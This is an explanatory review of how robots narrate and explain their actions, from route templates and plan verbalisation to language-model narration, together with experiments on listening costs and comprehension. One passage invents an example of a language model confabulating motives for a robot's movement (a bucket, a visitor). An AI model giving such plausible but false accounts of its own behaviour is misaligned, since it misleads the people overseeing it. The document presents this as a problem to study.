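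| Specificity: the amount of detail | General picture: the start and finish, the total distance or the time taken. Summary: the same information for each floor. Detailed narrative: every stretch of the route. |

The program picks the vocabulary, labels the points on the route with any necessary landmarks, and removes the parts the user didn't ask about. It then divides the rest into segments, fills in a sentence template for each one, and joins the sentences with "then".

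One trip took the robot from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. A researcher who wants named places, the whole route and full detail gets an account that begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues through the elevator, the seventh-floor bridge, the kitchen and another corridor to office 7416. Someone who walked with the robot on the seventh floor and only wants to know how far they went can ask for a general picture of that floor at Level 2 abstraction. The robot then says, "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

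Rosenthal and colleagues tested the program by running 24 randomly generated routes through all 36 combinations of settings, which produced 864 narratives. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, compared with 14 to 21 for summaries and 10 to 18 for general pictures. Summaries and general pictures were similar in length partly because half of the routes stayed on one floor, where both settings give the same text. The test confirmed that the settings change the text, but it involved no listeners, so it can't show whether people understood the robot better or would choose the right settings for themselves.

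The program builds its sentences from a record of the route, which works well for saying where the robot went. But the program treats planned and completed routes alike, so a narrative based on the plan would be wrong if somebody blocked the corridor and the robot went another way. The templates can also introduce mistakes. To avoid repetition, the program chooses at random between verbs it treats as synonyms, such as "visited" and "passed", so a robot might tell an office worker that it visited the kitchen when it only passed by.

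A route also gives few reasons for the robot's behaviour. Rosenthal and colleagues imagine an office worker asking why the robot was late, but a list of corridors and times wouldn't answer that. In Han and colleagues' terms, most of these narratives are summaries, not explanations. The same is true of much of what a household robot might recount, although in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, Zhu, Perera and colleagues aim to have a humanoid robot describe both which tasks it did and how it did them.

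Plans written in a formal planning language contain more of the reasons for a robot's actions. In the best-known such language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a designer lists the actions available to a robot, what has to be true before each action, and what each action changes. Suppose an underwater vehicle has to photograph a valve. It can take the photograph only if it is at the valve, and the action "go to the valve" makes that true. Software can find this dependency in the plan and express it as "I am going to the valve so that I can photograph it."

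*Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* takes this approach with an underwater inspection vehicle. Its system describes the vehicle's behaviour as it carries out a plan, including when it repairs the plan or makes a new one. The account can therefore change with the plan, which addresses the blocked-corridor problem. The robot also doesn't have to describe the steps in order, and *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) compares ways of choosing which to say first.

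The explanation still depends on the accuracy of the designer's model. If the model wrongly treats a valve as reachable, the robot will give a logical reason for a journey that cannot succeed. The dependency also explains only what the journey is for, not why the vehicle chose this plan over others that would also have produced a photograph. The planner may have scored thousands of alternatives, and "so that I can photograph it" would be equally true of most of them.

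### A robot that talks to itself

Pipitone and Chella (2021), in *What robots want?*, built a robot whose sentences help determine what it does next, whereas R5 and the Carnegie Mellon robot would behave the same with their voices switched off. They used Pepper, a humanoid made by SoftBank Robotics, which laid a lunch table with a human partner at the University of Palermo. The method imitates inner speech, the way people silently talk to themselves when they work through a problem, except that Pepper does it out loud.

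The self-talk runs on ACT-R, a software framework that cognitive scientists use to simulate human thinking. It has a memory of facts and a set of if-then rules. In one trial, the partner asks Pepper to put the napkin on the fork. Speech recognition picks out the keywords, and Pepper looks up their meanings and tells itself what it has to do. The program then processes this sentence as if Pepper had heard it, which triggers a rule that makes Pepper ask itself, "What does the etiquette require?" Pepper's memory lists the plate as the napkin's place, so Pepper remarks that the request breaks the rules of etiquette.

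That remark is fed back into the program and triggers a question to the partner, "Sorry, do you desire that?" When the partner says yes, another rule raises the value the program gives to the action. Pepper says it prefers to follow the partner's wish and starts moving the napkin. The cycle ends when no rule triggers another sentence.

Unusually, each sentence is one of the steps that lead to the action, and without it the next rule would not run. A listener is therefore following the actual process, at least for the decision about what to do. Separate software moves the arm, so the self-talk wouldn't explain why Pepper's grip failed.

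But Pepper's designers supplied its knowledge and rules in advance, and its words can make the program seem to do more than it does. "Mmmm, is my knowledge wrong?" sounds like real doubt, but a rule produces it when the partner asks for something that is already on the table. "I prefer" stands for an increase in a number. A sentence can therefore help cause an action and still give a false impression of the mind behind it.

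Pipitone and Chella tested the robot Pepper in 60 trials, 30 with self-talk and 30 without, all with the same participant. In each set, 20 trials contained a conflict: a request that broke etiquette, a request for something already on the table, or a fault in the robot. Pepper succeeded in 26 of the 30 trials with self-talk and 18 of the 30 without. The participant judged 28 trials transparent with self-talk and 12 without. Pepper took an average of about 59 seconds to start its action with self-talk, compared with about 4 seconds without.

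The higher success rate probably comes more from asking the partner than from self-talk. The silent version didn't fail in every conflict, since at least eight of its 18 successes came from trials with one. But in the two conflicts that the researchers describe step by step, it failed because it stopped or broke the rule, whereas the talking version asked what the partner wanted. When the partner confirmed that the napkin should go on the fork, placing it there counted as a success, although the silent version would have failed for doing the same thing. A fairer comparison would include a robot that only asks, "Do you really want it on the fork?", which might achieve most of the benefit in a few seconds.

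The transparency result is also weak evidence of understanding. "Transparent" meant that the participant believed the robot's behaviour could be reproduced, and nobody checked whether the participant could explain or predict it. In one trial without self-talk, the robot refused to pick up a fork that was already on the table and gave the reason aloud, yet the trial counted as not transparent. Perhaps the participant wanted to hear the reasoning as well as the result, but one person's answers can't show how common that is. Pipitone and Chella argue that the extra time isn't wasted, because the partner spends it listening or answering, though a partner in a hurry might still mind the delay.

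### Letting a language model write the explanation

These robots can say only what somebody has given them phrases, templates or rules for. A language model removes this limit because it can write a new sentence about almost any record it receives. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) introduces RONAR, a system that uses a language model to narrate a robot's experience. The narration can describe what the robot is doing, help diagnose failures, and help a person fix them. In the researchers' tests, RONAR outperformed earlier methods and made recovery from failures more efficient.

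The hard part is getting the right records to the language model. Robots produce several kinds of data, in large amounts and at different rates. At eight passes a second, R5's planner alone runs through its plan 28,800 times an hour, and a camera would add images on a different schedule. Other software therefore has to decide what to leave out and align the rest in time. If it misaligns the camera and motor records by half a second, the robot may appear to have turned before the obstacle came into view, and the language model would then have to give another reason for the turn.

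Gaps in the record are a bigger danger. Suppose a language model receives the names of the drives in R5's thirteen-second trace and a picture of the pen. It might write: "I noticed a bucket in my way, so I reversed carefully to avoid damaging it. Then I spotted a visitor and went over to say hello." This account is believable, but R5 reversed because an infrared sensor picked up a reflection. It doesn't recognise buckets, and nothing in its program concerns damage. It was roaming when something warm turned up in front of it, and it didn't go over to anyone.

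Language models tend to make this kind of mistake because of their training data. In most human writing, people who step back from something have a motive, and people who approach a stranger usually want something. A model trained on such writing is likely to give the robot a motive, whether or not it has one. The invented parts are as fluent as the accurate ones, so readers can't tell them apart by style. With the phrase list for R5, by contrast, a designer can check every sentence in advance.

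One way to control this is to give the model an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in the robot's world and the possible relations between them. For R5, it might include sensors, obstacles and drives, and the relation "triggered". The robot's software would record that a corner sensor detected an obstacle and that this detection triggered Emergency Avoid. The language model would be instructed to put those facts into good English and add nothing. Another program could then compare each claim in the sentence with the stored facts and reject the part about damage.

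The result can be nearly as faithful as vocalisation if the software records what triggered the drive. If it records only that an obstacle appeared and that the robot turned shortly afterwards, the claim that the robot turned because of the obstacle is still a guess, even if both recorded facts are true. An ontology also contains nothing about matters its designers left out. The model should report that the information is missing when asked about one of these, but a system that rewards helpful-sounding answers may not encourage that.

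This approach needs a controller with parts that people can name, which many newer robots lack. Instead, a single large neural network turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Its designers can train it to produce a description at the same time, so that the robot says "moving around the chair" as it does so. The description may not give the network's reasons for the movement, even though the same network produces both.

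Training doesn't guarantee that a robot's description gives the real cause of its behaviour. The network learns its descriptions from examples, which people or other models may have written after watching a robot move. If the floor is darker near the table in all of the training videos, and the robot slows down there, the network may learn to slow down on dark floors but say "slowing down for the table", because that is what the people who labelled the videos wrote. Its description would match every example and still be wrong about the cause. Nobody would notice until the robot slowed down on a dark floor with no table nearby.

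The order in which the network produces its outputs can help show whether the sentence influences the movement. If the network writes the sentence first and then uses it to work out the movement, the sentence can be part of the cause, much like Pepper's self-talk. If it produces the two side by side, the sentence may be only a commentary. Researchers can test this by replacing "go left around the chair" with "go right around the chair" inside the network and checking whether the robot changes direction. A change would show that the sentence affects the movement, but not that the chair was the reason for it. To test that, they would also have to remove the chair and see whether the robot still turns.

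## What does it cost to listen while doing something else?

An explanation takes time to hear, even when it gives the true cause of a robot's movement. At 150 words a minute, a 25-word explanation lasts ten seconds. In the invented trace, R5 backed away from the bucket in two seconds, so it would be doing something else for most of that explanation.

Reading is faster than listening to ordinary speech. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, so the same 25 words would take a little over six seconds. *A Lingering Question Addressed* describes silent reading as almost twice as fast as typical speech, so 150 words a minute is a reasonable figure for an ordinary speaking voice. But a robot could talk faster. Brysbaert also found that people read aloud at an average of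 183 words a minute, and several studies cited in *A Lingering Question Addressed* found that listeners still understood speech well at up to 275. At that speed the explanation would last five and a half seconds. Speed alone is therefore a weak objection to speech, though those results may not hold for someone who is busy or near a noisy motor.

Control over the pace matters more. A reader can jump to the word "obstacle", skip the rest, look away if interrupted and then go back. A listener can't skip ahead, and going back would take a replay button and another ten seconds. A reader can also leave the text until they are ready for it. But speech leaves the eyes free. A person can watch a robot's arm while hearing why it moved, and someone carrying a large box downstairs can't safely look at a screen.

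### Which tasks get in each other's way?

The *dual-task cost* is the drop in performance on a task when someone does a second task at the same time. If a driver repeats 80 out of 100 words correctly while parked but only 72 while driving, the cost is eight words, or 10 per cent of the parked score.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens's *multiple resource theory* predicts that two tasks done at once will interfere with each other more the more they share. Rann and Almor (2022), in *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance*, explain that the theory compares tasks in four ways. Tasks may use the same sense, sight or hearing. They may use the same code, which is spatial for steering and verbal for following a sentence. They may need the same stage of processing, either perceiving and thinking or choosing and carrying out a response. Two visual tasks may both need focal vision,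 which picks out detail such as print, or one may need only ambient vision, which takes in the surroundings.

For a warehouse worker near a robot, the sense and the code alone give these predictions:

| What the worker is doing | Overlap with a spoken explanation | Overlap with a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a loaded trolley | None | Sight |
| Reading an order list | Verbal code | Sight and verbal code |
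| Listening for where a truck is reversing | Hearing | None |
| Talking to a colleague | Hearing and verbal code | Verbal code |

Speech should therefore suit the worker with the trolley, whose eyes are busy but who isn't using words. The theory still allows for some interference, since steering and understanding a sentence both require some thought. Speech should interfere badly with a conversation, and a line of text would interfere less. For the worker reading the list, speech is still better than text, but either would interfere because the explanation and the list both consist of words.

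Rann and Almor's experiments give these predictions some support. Students used a steering wheel to keep a blue cylinder lined up with a yellow one that drifted from side to side, slowly or fast. Thirty of them heard recordings of strangers giving their name, job and employer, and had to remember the details for a test. Listening made their steering worse when the target was fast but had no significant effect when it was slow. Another 30 students read such statements on the screen and steered worse at both speeds.

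This comparison of listening with reading is imperfect. Different students did each, and the written statements appeared about every 15 seconds and the spoken ones about every 20. The text was also in the bottom-left corner, so students had to look away from the cylinders to read it. But a robot's screen would often make people look away from their work too, so this is partly a real disadvantage of text.

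When the target was fast, the students who only listened later filled in just 47 per cent of the missing details in the memory test. Nobody took the test without steering, so we can't tell how much of the forgetting was due to the steering. Still, a person can hear an explanation and forget about half of it within a few minutes.

### Driving while listening

Bak, Arnold and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test in *Dual-task costs of listening while driving in older and younger adults*. They put 24 younger drivers (average age 26) and 24 older drivers (average age 68) in a full-sized Audi A3 surrounded by a projected road. The drivers followed another car at 60 kilometres an hour, both on quiet rural roads and through a city with pedestrians, parked cars and a construction zone.

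As they drove, participants heard a woman speaking in sentences against the babble of six other people, and repeated each sentence aloud after hearing it. Her voice was 4 decibels louder than the background noise in the easier version and no louder in the harder one. Participants also did each task separately, listening in the parked car and driving without talking. The researchers scored listening by the share of 100 keywords repeated correctly, and driving by how much the car's position in its lane varied.

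The table compares doing both tasks together with doing one alone. Each number is the size of the change divided by its standard error. As a rule of thumb, a change with a number above 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. A larger number means a clearer effect, but not necessarily a bigger one.

| Measure and conditions | Younger drivers | Older drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping, rural, either voice level | No significant change | No significant change |
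| Lane-keeping, city, easier speech | Worse (3.3) | Worse (3.7) |
| Lane-keeping, city, harder speech | Worse (4.4) | Worse (8.5) |
| Keywords, rural, easier speech | No significant change | Worse (3.0) |
| Keywords, rural, harder speech | No significant change | No significant change |
| Keywords, city, easier speech | No significant change | Worse (2.6) |
| Keywords, city, harder speech | No significant change | Worse (5.2) |

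The younger drivers repeated the sentences as well in city traffic as they did when parked, but their steering got worse. A designer who checked only whether people had caught the robot's message would have missed the decline in steering. The older drivers did worse on both tasks in the city, and harder speech made their steering significantly worse than easier speech did. On rural roads they missed more words only when the speech was easier, which is odd and may be a chance result.

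The practical harm was limited. Drivers averaged fewer than two unintended lane departures in each eight-minute condition, and the number didn't differ significantly between conditions or age groups. But the older drivers were unusually healthy and had normal hearing, so many people their age would probably find it harder to combine the tasks.

The drivers had to remember each sentence and repeat it aloud, so some of the interference may come from speaking rather than listening. But people can repeat a sentence without thinking much about its meaning, as Bak and colleagues point out. A robot's explanation is useless unless the listener thinks about it, which takes effort that this experiment did not require. The drivers also had only six seconds between sentences, and a well-designed robot would talk far less than that.

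### Answering costs more than listening

Kunar, Cole and colleagues (2018), in *It is not good to talk*, compared taking part in a conversation with overhearing one. In most of their experiments, people had to track four of eight identical disks while the disks moved around a screen for three seconds. One disk then turned red, and people had to say whether it was one of the four.

Talking to the experimenter made people slower and less accurate, and the difficulty of the conversation hardly mattered. An easy question might ask for a birthday, while a hard one might ask whether people would rather keep the body or the mind of a 30-year-old until they were 90. Reaction times were no different between the two, and the error rates of 26 per cent with easy questions and 29 per cent with hard ones did not differ significantly. A robot therefore can't avoid disrupting a busy person's task just by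 asking easy questions.

Overhearing speech cost much less. When people heard the researcher's half of a phone conversation, their tracking was not significantly worse than in silence. In another experiment they listened to recordings through headphones, knowing that they would have to answer questions afterwards. They got 95 per cent of the questions right, so they were clearly paying attention. Their average reaction times depended on whether they were native speakers of the language they heard:

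| | Silence | Half a conversation | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers (14 people) | 795 ms | 771 ms | 829 ms |
| Non-native speakers (13 people) | 869 ms | 1,032 ms | 1,064 ms |

The differences for native speakers were not significant. Non-native speakers took 160 to 200 milliseconds longer when listening, which is long enough for someone walking past a robot to cover about 25 centimetres. The groups were small, and Kunar and colleagues divided people by language only after seeing an unexpected result, but the pattern fits the argument from fluency. In workplaces where many people use a second language, a talking robot may take up more of their attention than it did for the native speakers who tested it.

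Earlier work by Emberson and others found that half a conversation was more distracting than a whole one, possibly because it is harder to predict. The people in that work had simpler tasks, such as following a single dot, so they may have had more attention left to eavesdrop. The effect could matter for bystanders if an operator asks a robot questions through a headset and the robot answers aloud, since they would hear only the robot's half.

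Kunar and colleagues think their results are evidence against a strong version of multiple resource theory. That version would seem to predict little interference, because tracking disks uses sight while conversation uses hearing and speech. They prefer the view that all tasks draw on one limited supply of attention. However, in Wickens's multiple resource theory, tasks also compete when they share a stage of processing, and both working out an answer and tracking the disks involve thinking and choosing a response. Either view can explain why answering interferes with tracking, and both give reason not to demand a reply from someone who is busy.

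The interference seems to come mainly from planning what to say. Rann and Almor also had students greet each recorded stranger and repeat the details back. The students' steering got worse as they prepared to speak and started speaking, then improved while they were still talking. When the target moved fast, they later remembered 28 per cent of the details, compared with 47 per cent when they had just listened.

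This evidence supports Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson's view that dialogue takes thought and time. Conversation may be the easiest use of language for someone sitting in a café, but it can disrupt someone steering a trolley. A robot could reduce the problem by making a short announcement and letting the person decide whether to ask about it later.

### Do these costs appear with robots?

*Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation* (Han, Norton and colleagues, 2021) tested Wickens's theory on people driving a robot by remote control. The 11 participants, eight of them first responders, searched a five-room course for four hidden "threats". A targeting system showed them where a nearby threat was, either with a yellow line on the screen or with a ping in their headphones that seemed to come from the threat's direction. Every 30 seconds they also memorised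 five direction words, such as "up" and "left", and entered them on a game controller. These words appeared on the screen or came from a computer voice. Each person tried all four combinations.

The researchers found no advantage in making one kind of information visual and the other audible, although the theory predicts that people will do best this way. People took about eight minutes to clear the course in every condition, and the conditions did not differ significantly in the number of threats found, collisions or *workload*, the mental effort a task demands. The researchers measured workload with questions adapted from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand, effort and frustration. An overall test of the share of direction words entered correctly was just significant (p = 0.044), but no two conditions differed significantly after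 correction for multiple comparisons.

An experiment with only 11 people can reliably detect only a large effect. By a standard power calculation, a comparison of two conditions would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference were about as large as its standard deviation across people, and correcting for multiple comparisons raises that threshold. The experiment is therefore some evidence against a very large benefit from splitting information between the senses, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The choice of words may also have weakened the test, because remembering a string of directions such as "left" and "up" while steering probably requires some spatial thinking as well as verbal memory.

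Individual operators did seem to differ. Three were typically faster at the memory task when they heard the words, one did better when the words were on the screen, and another ignored the task altogether when everything was visual, perhaps from overload. Han and colleagues suggest that the theory may be more useful for occasional alerts than for continuous information. They cite a study in which army platoon leaders reacted fastest to sounds and slowest to visual signals. A spoken explanation is much longer than an alert, so it may not have the same advantage.

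A designer can also keep the same channel and reduce how much people have to take in at once. In *online explanation generation*, the robot divides an explanation into parts and gives each one while the plan is under way. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a voice assistant whose owner has run out of coffee beans and has a broken-down car. The assistant mentions the beans when he is about to make coffee and the car when he needs to call a taxi, rather than reporting both problems as soon as he wakes up.

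The software compares the robot's model of the task with an estimate of what the person knows. It works out what the person would expect the robot to do and finds the first step where the robot's plan differs. The robot then gives the person the few missing facts that make this step look sensible, and the process repeats for the rest of the plan. A later fact can make an earlier step look wrong, so one version of the method checks that everything the robot has done so far will still make sense. A simpler version considers only the next action, assuming that busy people won't reconsider earlier ones.

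Zakershahrak and colleagues tested the method with online participants who supervised a simulated Mars rover and judged whether each of its 30 actions was questionable. The researchers had inserted two random actions that were in fact questionable. They had also omitted some facts from the instructions, such as the rover's memory limit, so participants needed explanations to make sense of the other actions. While supervising the rover, participants also worked on three spatial puzzles. Of the 150 people recruited, 94 gave valid responses.

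| How people received the explanation | Accuracy | Actions judged questionable (correct answer: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| In parts, at random times | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| In parts that fitted the plan (three versions) | 85.2–87.2% | 4.9–5.3 |

People who received parts that fitted the plan also reported a lower workload than the other two groups (p = 0.0068). Zakershahrak and colleagues suggest that the small size of the parts explains most of the benefit. But the randomly timed explanations came one fact at a time, so their parts were at least as small, yet they produced the worst results. It seems more likely that people benefited from getting a fact when they needed it. Another possible explanation is that they had less to read, since one of the three versions contained three facts instead of five, but another version contained six and did about as well.

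The explanations in this experiment were written, so people could reread them. If a robot spoke them, five facts of eight words each would take 16 seconds together, or about three seconds each if split up. Splitting them could help even more in speech, because a listener can't look back at a fact that came too early. But each part would be a new interruption, and we can't tell from this experiment which effect would be stronger.

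### Can people hear the robot at all?

A well-timed explanation is no use to someone who can't hear it. Addlesee, Papaioannou and Lemon (2023), in *Building for Speech*, collected cases of robots that worked well in the laboratory but were too quiet elsewhere. In the lobby of a concert hall, researchers had to repeat every sentence a robot said. In a care facility for older people, a robot's only speaker faced the wrong way while it was guiding them. Researchers working in schools and in an assisted living facility had to attach extra speakers. Speakers are cheap and easy to buy, so Addlesee and colleagues recommend that designers fit several from the start, facing in different directions.

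Noise from the robot's own motors and fans is harder to deal with. It can mask the robot's voice and make it harder for the robot to recognise what people say. Software can filter out the noise, but it tends to remove some of the person's speech too, so people may have to repeat their questions. Quieter motors and fans would help, but they cost more than speakers and microphones.

A voice that is just loud enough to understand may still be too quiet for someone doing another task. In the driving experiment, older people steered worse when the voice was as loud as the background noise than when it was 4 decibels louder. Listening to a robot whose motors nearly drown out its voice may therefore take extra attention, even when people catch every word.

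Making the robot louder could create another problem, because people already dislike the noise robots make. Allen, Drummond and Kulic (2024), in *Robots Have Been Seen and Not Heard*, showed 182 people 20-second videos of five moving robots, including Pepper, a four-legged robot and a drone. About half heard the motors, footsteps and rotors, while the others watched silent versions. On seven-point scales, people who heard the sound rated how well they could focus near the robot 0.46 points lower, how calm and safe it made them feel 0.45 lower, and their willingness to share a home, workplace or public space with it 0.53 lower. The sound did not significantly change how much people liked the robots.

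These ratings are predictions by people watching a video, so they don't measure actual loss of concentration, and none of the robots spoke. But even the people who watched in silence gave the robots an average of only about 3.5 for focus, on a scale where 7 meant they could concentrate as if the robot weren't there. A spoken explanation would add to the noise for everyone within earshot, including people with no interest in what the robot was doing.

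## Do people understand a robot better when it talks?

Listening to a robot takes attention, so its speech should be useful, ideally by giving people a more accurate idea of what it is doing and why. Few experiments test this directly, because most studies of robots that explain themselves in words show the words on a screen. Wortham and Rogers are an exception. They had a robot called R5 mutter explanations of its behaviour aloud, then checked what people had understood. They compared the results with earlier experiments in which R5 was silent and a screen showed its plan.

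### R5 with a screen

In the earlier experiments, about half of the people only watched R5. The rest also saw the diagram of its six drives, which lit up the label of the drive in control.

People in the first experiment watched a five-minute video of the pen, filmed from both ends and from a camera on the robot. Wortham and colleagues matched the two groups as closely as they could, especially for gender and programming experience. At the science centre, a large monitor stood in front of the pen, and the researchers switched the diagram on for some periods and off for others over three days. Visitors watched for at least three minutes before receiving a questionnaire.

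People had to describe the robot's task, say why its lights flashed, and say what the researcher in the pen was doing. One marker scored each answer from 0 to 2. On the lights question, "to get someone to move, so that it can tell they are there" would presumably earn 2 points and "it has noticed something" 1 point. The scale was deliberately coarse, and nobody needed technical vocabulary to score well.

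| Experiment | Average without the diagram | Average with the diagram | Difference | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 1.86 (22 people, SD 1.42) | 3.39 (23 people, SD 2.08) | 1.53 | 0.86 |
| Science centre | 1.89 (28 people, SD 1.40) | 3.52 (27 people, SD 2.10) | 1.63 | 0.92 |

The standardised effect is the difference divided by the pooled standard deviation (SD), which combines the spread of scores within the two groups. For the video, the pooled SD is √[(21 × 1.42² + 22 × 2.08²) ÷ 43] = 1.79 points, so the standardised effect is 1.53 ÷ 1.79 = 0.86. The same calculation for the science centre gives 1.63 ÷ 1.78 = 0.92.

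Both effects are large by the usual convention. If the scores followed a bell curve, a person who had seen the diagram would score higher than one who hadn't in nearly three out of four comparisons. But the groups were small, and the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at roughly 0.2 to 1.5 for the video and 0.4 to 1.5 for the science centre.

Scores also varied more among people who saw the diagram, which suggests that some learned a great deal from it and others learned little or nothing.

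Visitors to the science centre weren't assigned to groups at random. Those who saw the diagram were on average eight years younger, and nine of the 27 had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with five of the 28 who didn't see it. These differences probably aren't the main reason for their higher scores, because the diagram helped almost as much in the video experiment, where the groups were better matched. A bigger worry is that only one person marked the answers. The marker didn't know who had seen the diagram, but could have guessed when an answer used one of its labels.

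The museum study's scale of 0 to 6 is also slightly puzzling, because four questions would make a maximum of 8 points. The four questions analysed include the ambiguous one about why the robot stopped, which Wortham and colleagues reworded to make clear that they meant the times when all its lights went out. Six people answered the reworded question correctly. If the maximum was 8, visitors with the diagram scored 44 per cent on average, not 59. The standardised effect would be the same either way.

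### The muttering robot

Wortham and Rogers replaced the diagram with a voice. According to their abstract, the voice significantly improved people's understanding, and the improvement was "comparable" with the one from the display. The voice had no significant effect on people's emotional response, though it may have made their feelings about the robot slightly more positive. The abstract gives no group sizes or scores, so a standardised effect cannot be calculated from it.

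The voice could be a good deal better or worse than the diagram even if the results looked "comparable". If each group had about 27 people, as at the science centre, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about one point out of 6. The comparison also seems to be with results from the earlier experiments, in which case other differences between the occasions could have affected it.

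At the science centre, 12 of the 27 visitors who saw the diagram said they felt happy, compared with five of the 28 who didn't see it. But the overall increase in reported emotions was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062).

The result appears in several publications, but none of them is a test by an independent group, so it is less well replicated than it looks. *Robot transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) also reports significant improvements from both graphics and voice, but as part of an overview of the same research programme. In the 2020 book *Transparency for robots and autonomous systems*, Wortham includes the muttering robot and draws the same conclusions from it.

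Wortham's doctoral thesis adds evidence from experiments with larger samples, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Wortham found that showing or speaking the robot's internal state significantly improved how accurately people understood it across a diverse international sample, and called this a robust result about humans in general. That slightly overstates the result, since people who do paid tasks online are used to following instructions and answering questions about what they have just watched, and may pay much more attention than a passer-by in a corridor.

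The thesis also reports that average accuracy did not exceed 59 per cent in any of its experiments, with or without a voice. The science centre visitors who saw the diagram averaged 3.52 out of 6, or 58.7 per cent, so the highest average may well be theirs. If so, nothing Wortham tried afterwards, including the voice, improved on the first live display.

Someone would score roughly 59 per cent by getting one question fully right, another partly right, and the third somewhere between partly right and wrong. Such a person knows something true about R5 but would still misjudge it fairly often. Some of the shortfall may come from the test itself, because a blank answer scores zero even when the person understood the robot and just didn't bother to type.

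Wortham's thesis also reports that the bee-like cover improved accuracy by itself, perhaps because people watched the robot more closely, although it gave them no information about the plan. The cover drew attention away from the diagram and the voice, which then helped less. The muttering may have improved people's understanding partly in the same way as the cover, by keeping their eyes on the robot.

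### Written reasons in an entrance hall

In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested whether an explanation helps a person predict what a machine will do in a new case, a property called *simulatability*. They left a humanoid robot called ARI in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days. It tried to start conversations with people who came in, and anyone who walked up to it could take a short test on its tablet. The robot greeted people aloud but gave its explanations in written Catalan.

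The robot used a simple formula to choose whom to greet. For each person in view, it multiplied its confidence that it had detected a body by an estimate of how engaged the person was, based on their distance and on whether the person and the robot were looking at each other. It waved at the person with the highest score if that score was above a threshold. Otherwise, it gave a general greeting.

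To explain a decision, the software changed one factor at a time in a model of this process until it found a value that would have changed the decision. For example, if the robot would have ignored Person A at three metres or more, then being closer than that was a reason for the greeting. The software did this automatically for each real decision. The tablet showed a photograph of the moment with the people labelled.

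Love and colleagues analysed 92 people, after excluding 23 who had interacted with the robot more than once. Each person read one of three kinds of text:

| Text | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only (30 people) | "I tried to get Person A to talk to me." | 0.06 |
| Decision and reason (31 people) | The same, plus "because they were looking at me" | 0.23 |
| Decision, reason and counterfactual (31 people) | The same, plus whom the robot would have chosen if Person A had not been looking | 0.03 |

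In the test, people had to imagine that someone called Bob was also there, typically two metres from the robot and looking at it. They then predicted what the robot would do if one detail changed, choosing from three possible actions or "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" 0, so guessing at random among the actions would average −0.33.

Love and colleagues report that people who read a reason predicted the robot's behaviour significantly better than people who read only the decision. Adding a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened otherwise, significantly reduced performance and cancelled the gain. This is surprising because people were tested on what the robot would do if something were different.

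They suggest that the extra sentence may have been too much to take in, or that it gave a false idea of the robot's intentions. "I would have tried to get Person B to talk to me" might sound as though the robot had wanted to talk to Person B and settled for Person A, when it had only compared numbers. The experiment didn't measure confusion or mental effort, so it can't show which suggestion is right.

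Both findings are tentative because two statistical methods give very different results. A simple t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives p-values of about 0.47 for the benefit of a reason and 0.39 for the harm from the counterfactual, neither close to significant. Love and colleagues found these effects with regression models, which may have treated the scores differently. Each person also answered only one question, and most were probably science or engineering students, who may find the logic of thresholds easier than other people do.

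Every participant read a sentence from the robot, so any benefit of the longer text came from the added reason and not just from the robot describing itself in words.

### Does a reason help, or just more words?

The best test also used written explanations. *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023) tested them online with videos of a simulated inspection robot moving around a petrol station. In five of the seven videos, the robot failed to complete its mission. After each video, participants chose from a list what had happened, read the robot's explanation, and chose again. The researchers scored each choice as right or wrong and calculated how much the explanation had changed the score. They analysed 238 sets of responses.

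Different people read different kinds of explanation. The control version only restated the goal: "My goal was to move from Point A to Point B." The others added the failed action, the reason for the failure, the history of the journey, or a combination of these. The word counts below are for the video in which the robot's battery ran low.

| Content of the explanation | Words | Change in identifying the fault |
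|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 11 | Very little |
| Failed action | 11 | Slightly worse, not significant |
| Failed action and reason | 21 | Better |
| Failed action and history | 32 | Slightly worse, not significant |
| Failed action, history and reason | 45 | Better |

Length doesn't explain this pattern. The 21-word version, which gave a reason, helped people understand the robot. The 32-word version, which gave a full account of the robot setting off, slowing down and stopping but no reason, helped no more than the 11-word control, though it did make people more confident in their answers. A robot that only narrates its movements may therefore teach people very little, especially if they can already see those movements.

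The test was easy in that a participant who read that the robot was "low on power" only had to pick the matching fault from the list. The experiment shows that people understood and believed the reason, which is useful if they need to know why a robot has stopped, but not that they could predict the next failure. Robb and colleagues also used text, so spoken reasons might work less well, particularly 45-word ones.

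### Harder robots to explain

A robot is harder to explain when its decisions don't follow a short list of rules. *HiBRIDGE* describes a small robot that talks with two people, who imagine they are in a shopping mall. A neural network decides whether the robot should speak, whether to address one person or the group, and what kind of remark to make, such as a question or an acknowledgement. A language model then writes the remark, and the robot says it aloud.

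The explanations were written and came from a separate process. Massimiliano Nigro and colleagues fitted decision trees, which are sets of branching yes-or-no tests, to imitate the network's choices. Another language model then turned the relevant branches into a paragraph. A "flat" explanation covered the final choice in a single step, while a "hierarchical" one went through the decisions that led to it. Both kinds describe the imitation, so an explanation could describe a tree accurately and still be wrong about the network.

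Twenty people took part online. When they saw the two explanations side by side, they preferred the hierarchical one in 45 of 80 choices and the flat one in 23. They liked both equally in seven cases and neither in five. This preference was significant, but when people rated the explanations separately, the average scores on a standard satisfaction questionnaire, 3.59 and 3.34, did not differ significantly.

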